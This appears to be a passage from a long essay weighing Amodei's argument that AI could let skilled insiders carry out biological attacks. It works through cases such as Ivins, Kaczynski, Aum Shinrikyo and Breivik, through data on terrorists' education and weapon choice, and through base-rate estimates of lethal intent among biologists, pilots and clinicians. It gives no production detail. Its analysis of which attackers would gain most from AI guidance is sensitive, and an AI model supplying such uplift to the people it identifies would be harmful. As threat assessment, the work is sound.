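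### Bruce Ivins

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Ivins, acting alone, mailed the anthrax letters of September and October 2001. He was a microbiologist who had by then worked for about 20 years at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, mostly on anthrax vaccines. In 2007 investigators traced the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained, and they then ruled out the other people who had access to it. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

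A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the FBI's methods in that case and published its findings in February 2011. It found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and that the genetic link to Ivins's flask was less conclusive than the department had stated. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI and the department replied the same day that the case rested on the whole investigation and not on the science alone; their reply is at the top of the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*. Ivins probably sent the letters, but anyone who cites him as an example of a murderous scientist is relying on a case that never went to trial.

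If the government is right, Ivins developed the intent to attack long after his training. By its account, his work seemed destined to fail unless something unexpected happened, he faced growing public criticism, and he felt abandoned in his personal life. His e-mails also showed worsening mental health. This account complicates the idea that a career makes a scientist less likely to attack, since in it the threat to his career gave Ivins a reason to do so. Screening had also failed. A panel of mostly psychiatric experts studied his medical records and concluded, in a report released in 2011, that they already contained enough to bar him from working with dangerous organisms.

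Ivins also needed little persistence. Investigators focused on the week or so before each mailing, when they believed the sender must have prepared the letters. Ivins kept an effective biological agent at work and knew how to handle it, while Aum worked for years without obtaining one. A low perseverance rate would protect much less against an insider like him than against someone who must start from nothing.

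It is unclear how many people Ivins wanted to kill. The letters to the media told recipients to take penicillin, and those to two senators said they contained anthrax. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to warn them. Five people died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. None of them was named on the recovered envelopes. If the sender mainly wanted to cause alarm and revive interest in a vaccine, then the low toll, far below that of many mass shootings, reflects his aims as well as the limits of the weapon. Ivins would then be a doubtful example of a skilled person who intended mass harm, although he did kill.

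### Theodore Kaczynski

Amodei calls Kaczynski probably the most famous example of a capable killer. Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Michigan in 1967, and taught at Berkeley for two years before he resigned and eventually moved to a cabin in Montana. A psychiatrist who examined him for the court in 1998 quoted his account of first deciding, as a graduate student in 1966, that he could kill.

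Kaczynski's case counts against the screening argument. He wanted to kill while he was still in training, and the wish didn't stop him from completing a demanding degree. Long study tests the ability to concentrate for years on a difficult problem, which he had in abundance. He didn't plant his first bomb until 1978, and he continued until 1995.

Ted Kaczynski's doctorate in mathematics is better evidence of his patience than of his ability to build bombs. His mathematics contributed little to the bombs, which he taught himself to make after leaving academic life. He had formed the intent to kill several years before he acquired that skill.

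Kaczynski sent or planted 16 bombs, most of them aimed at one person at a time, and killed three people. The one clear exception was a bomb he put on an American Airlines flight in 1979, which filled the cabin with smoke but did not destroy the aircraft. He wrote to the *New York Times* in 1995 that he had wanted to kill the many business people he expected to be on board, and that he was now glad the attempt had failed, because some of the passengers would have been innocent. Joy's remark that the world was lucky Kaczynski had not trained as a molecular biologist assumes that he would have used a plague if he'd had one. The airliner bomb supports this, but he usually chose his victims with care, which is evidence against it. His regret deserves less weight than the attempt, since he expressed it 16 years later in a letter written to win public support.

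### The doctors accused in Gujarat and Delhi

In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor carrying material suitable for making ricin, a plant poison. Peter Bergen, a historian of terrorism, reports the case in CTC Sentinel (2026) and says the doctor had links to Islamic State Khorasan, Islamic State's Afghan affiliate. He compares it with two earlier ricin plots, by a militant in Britain in 2003 and an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018. None of the three men used the poison, and Bergen considers ricin almost useless to terrorists without real expertise in chemical weapons. Despite his medical training, the doctor chose much the same unpromising weapon as the two earlier plotters, who had no medical degrees.

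On 10 November, a few days after the arrest, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. India's National Investigation Agency identified the driver as a doctor who taught at a university outside the city. Around that time, police had arrested several other doctors and seized a large quantity of explosives. These are claims by police and investigators, and they do not establish when the accused came to want to kill, or whether someone recruited them for their skills or only because they were willing.

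The two cases show that a medical degree, with the income and standing it brings, doesn't reliably prevent someone from joining a plot. They are much weaker evidence that such people would choose biology. The Delhi attackers used a car bomb, which requires no knowledge of disease. Practising medicine also takes very different skills from producing a pathogen, so not every doctor should be counted as capable of a biological attack.

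### Anders Breivik

Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight with a car bomb in Oslo and 69 by shooting, most of them at a youth camp. He had no scientific training and had not finished secondary school. The manifesto he released that day advocated the use of biological weapons, anthrax in particular. Bleek points out that no evidence emerged that he had obtained the bacterium or could have produced it.

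Breivik wanted to kill many people, was interested in a biological agent, and had the patience to prepare alone for months on a rented farm. He lacked only the skill, and used the methods within his reach. Amodei concedes that most disturbed individuals may be too impatient for a project that takes months, and he may well be right. Breivik was an exception, and expert help would matter most for people like him. Even with that help, he might still have preferred a bomb and guns, since he wanted to kill his political enemies in particular and an infectious disease would have spread to other people too.

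### The order in which skill and intent arise

In the cases where people had the skill before the intent, something had weakened the restraint that a career normally provides. According to the government, Ivins believed his life's work was failing. Aum's scientists had given up their careers. The cult required members who sought a higher state of consciousness to renounce the world and hand over everything they owned, which removed most of what they might have feared to lose. When assessing a trained person, it therefore matters whether they still value their place in the world, which their qualifications don't show.

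Attackers whose intent came first lacked a skill and had to acquire it or do without. Kaczynski taught himself, and Breivik settled for conventional weapons. A more worrying possibility is a person who takes up biology in order to kill. None of the six cases here fits that description. This would take years of study, though Kaczynski's doctorate suggests that a wish to kill need not prevent that. Participants in a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving Strategies for Preventing, Countering, and Responding* (2023), were concerned about people who might join laboratories to pass information to terrorists.

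In Aum, the intent began with one man and the skill belonged to others. Counting only people who have both traits misses such partnerships. In the invented country, the expected number of people with both was 0.01. If each of the 100 willing people had a one in 100 chance of recruiting a single capable person, the expected number of partnerships would be 1, a hundred times larger. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek allow for such partnerships in CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022). They treat the "rogue scientist" as a separate class of lone attacker, and they rate a group known to have one at the scientist's capability or its own, whichever is higher. They don't consider this combination typical.

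Recruitment is hard, though. Asahara needed years and thousands of followers to gather his specialists, and their biological weapons still failed. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had less success at recruiting. Before the attacks of September 2001 he met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed from its weapons programme in 1999 for his militant views. Bergen reports that Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of a nuclear bomb, which is far less than he would have needed to build one.

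An AI system that gave expert help would replace the recruited specialist, and its user would not have to convert anyone or trust them to keep a secret. It would have helped Ivins little, because he already had the knowledge and the material. It would have helped Breivik more, and perhaps Aum most, since Aum had money, determination and laboratories but was short of practical knowledge. Danzig's remark about a hands-on feel for bacteria is a reason to doubt that written advice can supply that kind of knowledge.

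### What six cases leave out

These case histories leave out people in similar circumstances who harmed no one. Nobody has counted the microbiologists who, like Ivins, saw their work threatened and felt abandoned but never attacked anyone. There must be a great many of them, so his troubles explain his conduct only in hindsight and would be nearly useless for identifying the next attacker.

Fame also distorts the sample. Amodei notes that skilled killers become huge stories because they are so unusual. The standard databases are limited too, since they cannot include plots that nobody discovered. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek explain that the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records only attacks and attempted attacks, while a more specialised database on unconventional weapons also includes plots and efforts to acquire materials.

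Aum's case shows that a terrorist group's work on biological weapons can go undiscovered for years. The authorities did not notice when the cult released supposed toxin in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of its buildings. The police collected samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had broken up in 1994, before it used sarin, the largest biological weapons programme any terrorist group is known to have run might never have come to light.

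## What datasets of attackers show about education and choice of weapon

Datasets that list everyone involved in a set of attacks include the drivers and lookouts as well as the famous attackers, so they are less skewed by fame than a handful of biographies. Some record what terrorists studied, which is evidence about whether training makes people less inclined to kill. Others record attempts to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which gives some idea of how often people who want to kill come to want to use a pathogen.

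### Graduates and engineers among jihadists

Bergen and Pandey (2006), in *The Madrassa Scapegoat*, traced the schooling of the 79 people responsible for five attacks: the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the US embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, September 11, the Bali nightclub bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005. They found that 54% had attended college and only 11% had attended a madrassa, the type of Islamic religious school that American officials often blamed after September 11 for producing terrorists. Of those who had attended college, 58% had scientific or technical degrees, most commonly in engineering, followed by medicine.

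These averages combine planners and other members, who often differed in education. All 12 men behind the 1993 bombing had been to college, compared with five of the 22 behind the Bali attack. In the September 11 plot, the four pilots and all the senior planners had studied at universities, but only six of the 15 "muscle" hijackers had. The masterminds of all five attacks had degrees. A group apparently needs a few educated people to plan a large attack and can recruit anyone willing for the other roles, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it combined specialists with ordinary followers.

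Bergen and Pandey infer that large attacks require technical skills that a madrassa doesn't teach. If so, we can learn mostly about what it takes to succeed from their sample, and very little about who wants to try. They chose five of the worst anti-Western attacks, all completed, and left out others, such as the 2004 Madrid train bombings, because they could find too little about the attackers' schooling. In the five attacks they kept, they could not establish the education of about a fifth of the people involved.

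The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog assembled a larger sample that depends less on whether attacks succeeded. Their 2009 article *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals*, later expanded into the book *Engineers of Jihad*, covers 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from Hamas to small Egyptian cells. Of the 404 names, 75 came from Bergen and Pandey. Gambetta and Hertog found the educational level of 284 people, of whom 196 (69%) had been to university. In the Arab world of the 1980s, about 12% of young people enrolled.

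The subject studied is known for 178 of the 196 militants with a university education, and 78 of those 178, or 44%, had studied engineering. Among male students in the militants' home countries, the share was about 18%. The odds that a militant with a university education had studied engineering were therefore about three and a half times the odds for those male students. Islamic studies was second with 34 people, while medicine had 14 and the sciences had seven.

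Gambetta and Hertog then looked for engineers in other violent movements. The table gives the groups for which they could count university subjects.

| Group | People with university study traced | Engineers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists, Muslim world | 178 | 78 (44%) |
| Violent Islamists based in the West | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Saudi violent Islamists (some also in the first row) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
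| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 (11%) |
| Far right, Germany and Austria | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Red Army Faction, West Germany | 17 | 0 |
| Red Brigades and other Italian far-left groups | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Anarchists, 19th and 20th centuries | 54 | 6 (11%) |

Law and humanities students dominated the far left almost everywhere. The exceptions were Turkey and Iran, where a 1977 survey of left-wing guerrillas in ten countries, cited by Gambetta and Hertog, found many engineers in the groups. On the far right, engineers appeared regularly, but their share of the movement's graduates was no higher than among graduates in general, and few members were graduates.

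### Blocked careers and a cast of mind

Gambetta and Hertog reject the idea that terrorist groups recruited the engineers to build bombs. They found no evidence that groups in general chose recruits for their technical skills, and a few specialists usually make the bombs for everyone. Many of Hamas's engineers were senior managers with no technical role. Groups with few engineers, such as the Irish Republican Army and the Basque separatists of ETA, do not seem to have been any less destructive. Gambetta and Hertog also doubt that friends recruiting friends in the same faculty explains the pattern, because engineers were common in several networks that formed independently.

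They propose two causes that work together. One is relative deprivation, the gap between what people expect and what they get. Engineering in the Middle East and North Africa is prestigious and hard to get into, and governments there encouraged mass enrolment with talk of technical progress. A graduate who finds no matching position has more to resent than someone who never expected one. Relative deprivation would explain why engineers joined the left in Turkey and Iran but not in West Germany. It would also fit the Saudi exception, if engineers there found the careers they hoped for.

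The other cause Gambetta and Hertog suggest is mindset. They think engineering attracts people who dislike ambiguity and want clear answers, and who may therefore find an ideology of strict social order appealing. Their best evidence is a 1984 survey of American college teachers. Among the men, 46% of engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 25% of medical academics, 22% of natural scientists and 11% of social scientists. An earlier survey found much the same ranking among undergraduates, which suggests that people with these views choose engineering and don't simply acquire them there. But surveys of American teachers and students are only indirect evidence about attackers in other countries, and the evidence from those countries is thinner.

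Both causes complicate Amodei's view that long study screens experts and a career restrains them. The engineers had completed demanding training, but it didn't exclude people drawn to an authoritarian movement and may have attracted some of them. Many also lacked the rewards that their training had seemed to promise. If careers are what restrain experts, a biologist's training is much less reassuring in a country or decade where biologists can't find work.

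### How much the selection effect explains

Amodei answers the evidence about educated terrorists by pointing to a selection effect. This is a good reply to Bergen and Pandey, whose sample contains only completed large attacks, but a weaker one to Gambetta and Hertog, because many people on their lists never carried out an attack and most of the attacks that did take place needed little expertise. For selection to explain the whole excess of engineers, an engineer would have to be about three and a half times as likely as another graduate with the same intent to end up on the list, and it is hard to see why that would be so for truck bombs.

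Selection by recruiters is another filter, and it may matter more. Al-Qaeda's founding rules said that members should ideally have a college degree, and a British intelligence dossier described campus recruiters who looked for people with technical and professional qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. Gambetta and Hertog think the recruiters wanted people who were disciplined and obedient as well as clever. Their evidence therefore allows for some deliberate recruitment of engineers, though not necessarily for their skills. Whatever the motive, a willing man rejected for lacking a degree would not appear in any of the datasets. This could explain part of the gap between 69% and 12%, but nobody knows how much.

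Doctors and scientists are more relevant to biological weapons than engineers are. They make up 21 (12%) of the 178 militants whose subject of study Gambetta and Hertog established. In Egypt and Jordan, medicine, pharmacology and the sciences accounted for around 10% of male students, so these subjects were about as common among violent Islamists as among students generally. They were much more common in non-violent Islamist parties and movements, where doctors and scientists outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59. In violent groups, engineers outnumbered doctors and scientists by 78 to 23. Students of medicine and science were apparently drawn to Islamist politics, but less often to violent groups.

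This is the closest the education data come to the negative correlation that Amodei suspects, but it only compares some graduates with others. Doctors and scientists still seem more common among the militants than in the whole population. If about 12% of young people went to university and a tenth of those studied medicine or science, roughly 1% of the population had such training, compared with at least 5% of the 404 militants. This estimate is crude because it mixes figures from different countries, and recruiters' preferences may explain some of the difference.

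The Western sample fits Amodei's view better. Gambetta and Hertog listed 265 people who had carried out or plotted attacks in the West up to the end of 2006. They could trace university study for only 33 of them, or 12.5%, although enrolment in the West is far higher than in the Arab world. About a fifth had a criminal background, and the 38 people for whom they found only an occupation all had non-professional jobs. The list may understate how educated people willing to attack are, because it includes many whom police stopped before they acted, and less skilled plotters are probably easier to stop. But the gap is large, and most people who tried to kill for this cause in rich countries do not seem to have been students or professionals.

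The figures rule out a general law that educated people are less inclined to political violence, but they provide very little evidence about virologists. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay by Olvera published by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, quotes two experts whose estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes range from under a hundred to tens of thousands. Even if the number were 30,000, that would be about one adult in 9,000, and a random sample of 404 adults would contain none of them about 95% of the time. A sample of this size could not show whether such people were ten times as likely as others to become terrorists or a tenth as likely. Gambetta and Hertog also point out that militant engineers are a minuscule share of all engineers.

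### Who has tried to use biological agents

Education data cover terrorists in general, nearly all of whom used guns and explosives. The fullest public record of attempts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is a database called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), which Markus Binder and Gary Ackerman described in a 2021 article. Its 2017 edition contains only 107 biological incidents, even though it counts plots as well as attacks. The broader Global Terrorism Database lists 38 biological events among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02%.

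Binder and Ackerman could identify the agent in 86 cases, and most of these also could not have started an epidemic. In 53 of them the agent was a toxin, a poison that a living organism makes and that does not spread from person to person. Ricin was the toxin in 36 of these. The database therefore includes many people who wanted to use a biological agent, but it is a poor guide to how many wanted to start an epidemic.

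Terrorism researchers would probably class the motives of Amodei's disturbed loner as idiosyncratic, a category that includes personal grudges and delusions. Such motives appear in roughly 17% of POICN's biological incidents. In a related dataset of people who pursued chemical or biological weapons, idiosyncratic attackers mostly went after individuals, and 27 of 51 cases involved contaminated food or products. These people had method-specific intent, since they chose poison over a gun or a knife, but few seem to have had mass-harm intent. A count of people interested in biological agents therefore overstates the number who want to kill thousands with one.

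Ackerman and Lauren Pinson found that 31% of recorded events in which a lone actor pursued a biological weapon ended with the release of an agent, compared with 19% for formal organisations. Organisations have more money and people, but lone actors mostly tried cruder agents, which are easier to release. A lone actor who gives up also leaves little trace, while an organisation's abandoned plan may survive in seized documents or a member's confession. If many lone actors' failures go unrecorded, their true release rate is lower than 31%, perhaps much lower.

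The classification scheme that treats the "rogue scientist" as a separate class of lone attacker also rates how likely attackers with each type of ideology are to want various agents and delivery methods, and how likely each type of attacker, from a lone individual to a state-sponsored group, is to manage them. On its scale from "very low" to "very high", apocalyptic cults have the greatest interest in sophisticated weapons, and every type of attacker is rated less capable as the weapon becomes more sophisticated. The ratings are expert judgements informed by POICN, and the scheme's designers call them preliminary.

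The scheme scores motive and capability separately. Its designers acknowledge that the two are not independent in practice and leave their interactions to later research. The scores can show that cults want advanced weapons and that lone scientists might be able to make them, but not how often a scientist shares a cult's aims. That frequency would come from a joint distribution of motive and capability, and about a hundred incidents, few of them involving trained biologists, would give only a very rough estimate of it.

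### Why most attackers would not choose a virus

Biological weapons may be rare because they are hard to make or because attackers don't want them. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and reports that they believe in both causes. AI would do less to change the second, which they explain by arguing that a virus is a bad weapon. An attacker can't choose when it strikes or whom it infects, and a vaccination campaign to protect the attacker's own side would reveal the plan. They argue that a bomb, a gun, a chemical or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable for almost any real goal. Olvera adds that AI is making those methods easier too, so it has not yet much changed which weapon makes sense for someone who wants to do harm.

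The last point holds only if AI helps about equally with every method. Someone who can already buy a rifle gains little from an AI system's advice on shootings, while someone who knows no biology might gain a lot from its advice on viruses. AI could therefore narrow the gap between the two methods even if a gun remained more practical. Her interviewees also know more about laboratories than about killers, so their account of what attackers want deserves less weight than their account of what is difficult.

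Figures on actual killings support them, however. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters killed five, although the man the government blames for them was among the country's leading specialists. On New Year's Day 2025 a supporter of Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, which took no special skill. Judging by this record, an attacker who wanted a high death toll would choose a gun. But the record contains no successful attack with a contagious agent, so it can't show how many people one might kill.

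Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, reach a similar view from the history of terrorism and technology. They argue that terrorists adopt new means of communication early but are conservative about how they attack, preferring tools that are cheap, easy to get and reliable. They also argue that terrorists are inventive with ordinary objects but seldom work at the frontier of knowledge. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bombs around a Swiss pocket timer meant to remind motorists about parking meters. Political leaders warned repeatedly of terrorist cyberattacks after 2001, yet as of May 2026 Glazzard and his colleagues could not find a destructive cyberattack that anyone had confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation.

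Glazzard and colleagues discuss a framework of nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists. The weapon should be multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Nobody has tested the list empirically, they note, but it helps to show what AI might change. Expert guidance could make a pathogen less complicated to produce, and perhaps more reliable. It would do little to make the pathogen safe to handle, and it would not make the work enjoyable for someone who wants combat.

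Yet the same authors think difficulty largely explains why terrorists have so rarely used chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which weakens the case that attackers will keep preferring conventional ones. Some groups have used unconventional weapons when they were easy to get. Chlorine is widely available in the Middle East for treating water, and al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Islamic State later used similar devices dozens of times. A former CIA officer who worked against the earlier network said its victims died from the blasts, not the gas. The bombers were thus willing to keep trying an unconventional weapon that worked worse than an ordinary one. If attackers avoid unconventional weapons because they are hard to get, easier access would weaken that aversion.

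A lack of control also deters some attackers more than others. A nationalist movement that released a contagious disease would infect its own supporters, but uncontrolled spread appeals to an apocalyptic cult or a group that wants to remove most of humanity. In the 1970s, a Chicago group called RISE sought biological weapons to kill off most people and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. The classification scheme's designers expected the COVID-19 pandemic to make contagious agents slightly more attractive to the few groups with limitless aims and less attractive to most others. If so, the practitioners' view holds for the typical terrorist but not for the rare one who would pose the greatest danger.

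### Fashions in killing

Amodei regards this reluctance as the best objection to his own argument. He adds that attackers might avoid biological weapons because they could infect themselves and because such weapons don't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. He grants that society may get lucky, with motive and ability never combining in the way an attack would require.

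He replies that this is flimsy protection. The motives of disturbed loners can change unpredictably. The objection also ignores ideological terrorists, who have often shown great patience, as the September 11 hijackers did. He also expects that someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible will probably appear eventually. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would remove the problem of aiming such weapons and create another motive. Olvera's practitioners say that this development, automated laboratories, and economic upheaval that leaves more people disgruntled could all make biological weapons more attractive.

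As evidence that motives change, he cites the shift from serial killing to mass shootings, which he attributes to murderers copying one another rather than to any new technology. If preferences can change like that, killers in ten years might want to use a virus even though today's killers don't.

He gives no figures, and technology may have played a larger part than he allows. Glazzard and colleagues observe that while politicians worried about exotic weapons, terrorists were finding new value in knives and vehicles, and that the most important technical developments were in broadcasting attacks, such as livestreaming on social media. A killer who wants an audience may choose a method for how it looks on a screen. A disease that spreads unseen for weeks doesn't suit that purpose well, although the panic it caused would attract enormous attention.

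Serial killing and mass shooting both use means that ordinary people already had, and each new killer could copy the last one quickly. These examples don't show that a fashion can spread to a method that takes months of technical work.

Amodei's remark that a rare motive need arise only once holds only if it arises in someone who persists and succeeds. If ten people a year settled on a pathogen and each had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the expected wait for a successful attack would be a century. At one in 20, it would be two years. Weapon preference reduces the number of people who try, while AI might change each person's chance of success.

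The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the danger if some attacks could kill far more people than a shooting. Suppose that one willing attacker in 50 would choose a contagious pathogen and the rest guns, and that a successful release killed 10,000 times as many people as a successful shooting. The pathogen would then account for more expected deaths than the guns unless each attempt with it was at least 200 times less likely to succeed. For an untrained person today, success may well be that much less likely, since even Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks harmed nobody.

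## How common harmful intent is among scientists and engineers

Nobody has directly measured how many trained scientists and engineers want to cause mass harm. People who want to do so rarely admit it, and if they number a few per million, even a survey that everyone answered honestly would have to reach hundreds of thousands of scientists to find one. Lists of known terrorists include too few biologists to show whether people trained in biology are more or less inclined than others to kill on a large scale. The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of known attacks, records of people whom the authorities barred from working with dangerous pathogens, killings by members of other trained professions, and surveys about violent thoughts.

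### Known attacks per trained person

The simplest estimate takes the number of known attacks by trained people and divides it by the person-years in which they could have attacked. One person followed for ten years contributes ten person-years. Olvera notes that the United States has had only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The government blames Ivins, so the count is one.

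The number of trained people is harder to settle, and two experts whom Olvera consulted started from very different totals. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, counted about 100,000 people in academic biology, roughly 40,000 faculty members and 60,000 doctoral students. Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000, which includes technicians and people with PhDs who work in industry. Sharkey's count would leave out Ivins, who worked in an Army laboratory, so Montague's wider group is the better match.

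A population of 550,000 people over the 35 years from 1990 to 2024 amounts to about 19 million person-years. One attack in that time is a rate of 0.05 per million people per year. If attacks are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 0.001 to 0.3, a range of more than 200-fold. A second attack by a trained biologist would double the estimate to 0.1, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.4.

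Sharkey and Montague also estimated how many people in their totals could misuse a viral genome. Sharkey estimated 6,000 to 10,000 academics, after allowing for skill, equipment and the ability to work out the method unaided. Montague was stricter about the last technical step and about who could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough, and estimated 40 to 70. The table uses the middle of each range. When a group has no cases, the highest rate compatible with its record is roughly three divided by its person-years.

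| US population | People | Person-years, 1990–2024 | Fatal attacks | Compatible rates, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life scientists and technicians | 550,000 | 19 million | 1 | 0.001 to 0.3 |
| The same people, without the anthrax letters | 550,000 | 19 million | 0 | 0 to 0.16 |
| Academics able to misuse a viral genome (Sharkey) | 8,000 | 280,000 | 0 | 0 to 11 |
| Academics able to misuse a viral genome (Montague) | 55 | 1,900 | 0 | 0 to 1,600 |

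If each of Montague's 55 people had a 1 in 640 chance of attacking each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no attack in 35 years, so their record rules out only higher rates. A clean record shows less about intent when fewer people have the skill. All these figures also apply a recent headcount to the whole period. Biology employed fewer people in 1990, so the true number of person-years is smaller and the rates are somewhat higher.

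Deciding what to count as an attack is also difficult. Olvera lists four incidents that killed nobody, including a *Salmonella* attack meant to influence a local election and a release of fruit flies against Californian crops. Including them would raise the count without adding anyone who clearly wanted thousands of deaths. Righetti cites the researcher Seth Carus, who counted 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological agents. In eight of those cases, the terrorists acquired an agent. That success rate is surprisingly high for something so difficult, which suggests that the count misses people who were interested but made no progress.

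The main problem with estimating intent from a count of attacks is that nobody knows what proportion of people with the intent act on it. If one in a hundred biologists who intended mass harm carried out a fatal biological attack in a given year, the number with that intent at any time would be a hundred times the yearly number of attacks.

### What security screening finds

Screening records could help estimate how common harmful intent is because they include people who never attacked anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, grants access only to people who pass an FBI security risk assessment. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, which lasts three years. That year the programme granted 4,210 approvals and denied access to 18 people, or about one denial for every 230 approvals. Annual denials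 had ranged from 10 to 30 since 2015.

The assessment electronically checks records against the grounds for denial listed in federal law. Of the 18 people denied, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for serious crimes, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a formal ruling of mental incapacity. None was denied for terrorism. There is no reason to count any of the 18 as a would-be killer, since immigration status and drug use are almost no evidence of a wish to cause mass death. Counting all of them would imply a rate of more than 4,000 per million.

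A clean record is also poor evidence of harmless intent. The check can find court rulings but not psychiatrists' notes, and the experts who reviewed Ivins's case found that his medical records contained grounds to bar him. People with serious convictions may also never apply, or may fail an employer's own checks first.

Security incidents at registered laboratories are no more revealing. The programme reported 14 to the FBI in 2024. Nine were reported as losses of pathogens or toxins, but eight of those turned out to be record-keeping errors. The other five included a trespasser who never reached a secure area and a suspected phishing email. A theft by someone planning an attack could look like a record-keeping error at first, but there is no sign that any of these was such a theft.

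Personnel reliability programmes go further than a records check, because they assess and monitor staff over time to reduce security risks. Figures on how many people they remove from biological laboratories would be more useful than denials, but none seem to be public. Such figures would also need careful reading, because supervisors may suspend people for problems such as heavy drinking, which cast doubt on their judgement and are far more common than a wish to kill.

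Calculating a rate only for people on the approved list would be misleading, because we would be choosing that group on the grounds that the accused man belonged to it. If about 8,900 people had held such access throughout the 35 years, one attack among them would give 3.2 per million per year, about 60 times the rate for all life scientists. Choosing a group because it includes a known killer always makes the rate look high, and a narrower group, such as anthrax specialists at one institute, would make it look far higher.

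### Pilots who crashed their passengers

Airline pilots are a useful comparison for biologists with access to dangerous pathogens. Both groups train for years, undergo checks and have careers to lose. But a pilot can kill more than a hundred people within minutes using the plane they are already flying. Because almost nothing prevents a pilot who wants to crash from doing so, the number of deliberate crashes should be close to the number of pilots who wanted to crash.

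For *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, Kenedi and colleagues (2016) searched medical and aviation records up to April 2015, excluding terrorism and military missions. They found 18 cases in which a suicidal pilot or passenger killed or tried to kill others in or with an aircraft. In six of these, an airline pilot crashed a plane carrying passengers, and the six crashes killed 572 people in total. In the first, in 1982, a Japan Air captain's crew wrestled the controls from him and saved 147 people. In the last, in 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot killed 150 people.

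A China Eastern airliner that dived from 29,000 feet in 2022, killing everyone on board, is likely a seventh case. Flight-recorder data from US investigators show that someone in the cockpit cut the fuel to both engines, according to The Irish Times' *New data suggests struggle in cockpit before deadly Boeing 737 plane crash* (2026). A former accident investigator told the paper that the dive was intentional and that at least two people seemed to be fighting over the controls. The Chinese government has released very little of its own investigation. The Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 does not belong in the count. Its fuel switches also moved to the cut-off position, but investigators had not established why, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

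The number of pilots has grown greatly since 1982. Boeing's *Pilot and Technician Outlook 2025-2044* (2025) gives 315,000 active pilots in 2024, while AOPA, a US association of pilots and aircraft owners, cites an estimate of 382,000 commercial aviation pilots worldwide. If the average from 1982 to 2024 was 200,000, there were 8.6 million pilot-years, and seven deliberate crashes give a rate of about 0.8 per million pilots per year, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

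The rate could be lower, because Kenedi and colleagues class three of their six cases as only probable. Without those three and the China Eastern crash, it falls to 0.35. It could also be higher, because they regard their counts as a lower limit and investigators seldom conclude that a crash was deliberate without clear proof. Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* cites an industry estimate of 601 million airline flights between 2004 and June 2022. Three of the seven crashes fall in that period, or about one for every 200 million flights.

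These pilots probably did not have mass-harm intent in the full sense. Most may have wanted mainly to die, and accepted the deaths of their passengers. Kenedi and colleagues observe that everyone killed in the six cases was on board, and that none of the pilots aimed at a residential area. A pilot who wanted the highest possible death toll would probably have chosen a crowded target. But a pilot who wanted to kill many people and survive would not appear in these figures, because a crash would not have served that aim.

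### Clinicians who murdered patients

Doctors and nurses also have lethal means at hand, and some have used them to kill patients for years. The American nurse Charles Cullen confessed to killing at least 40 patients over 16 years. In 2000, a British court convicted the physician Harold Shipman of 15 murders, and a government report later put the number closer to 250. The US television network A&E reports both cases and quotes Beatrice Yorker, who studies such killings and counts more than 151 prosecutions worldwide since 1970 for the serial murder of patients.

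The heparin case report *Fourteen Deaths from Suspected Heparin Overdose in an Italian Primary-Level Hospital* cites a review of Western cases in which 40% occurred in the United States. Applying that share to Yorker's total gives about 60 American prosecutions in roughly 50 years. Assuming the country had roughly three million doctors and nurses on average, the rate is about 0.4 prosecutions per million per year. This estimate is crude because it combines two samples that were compiled differently, and a prosecution is not always a conviction. A narrower definition would give fewer cases. *Pre- and post-offence behaviours of healthcare serial killers as a confidence game* found 58 killers in the Americas and Europe between 1970 and 2010.

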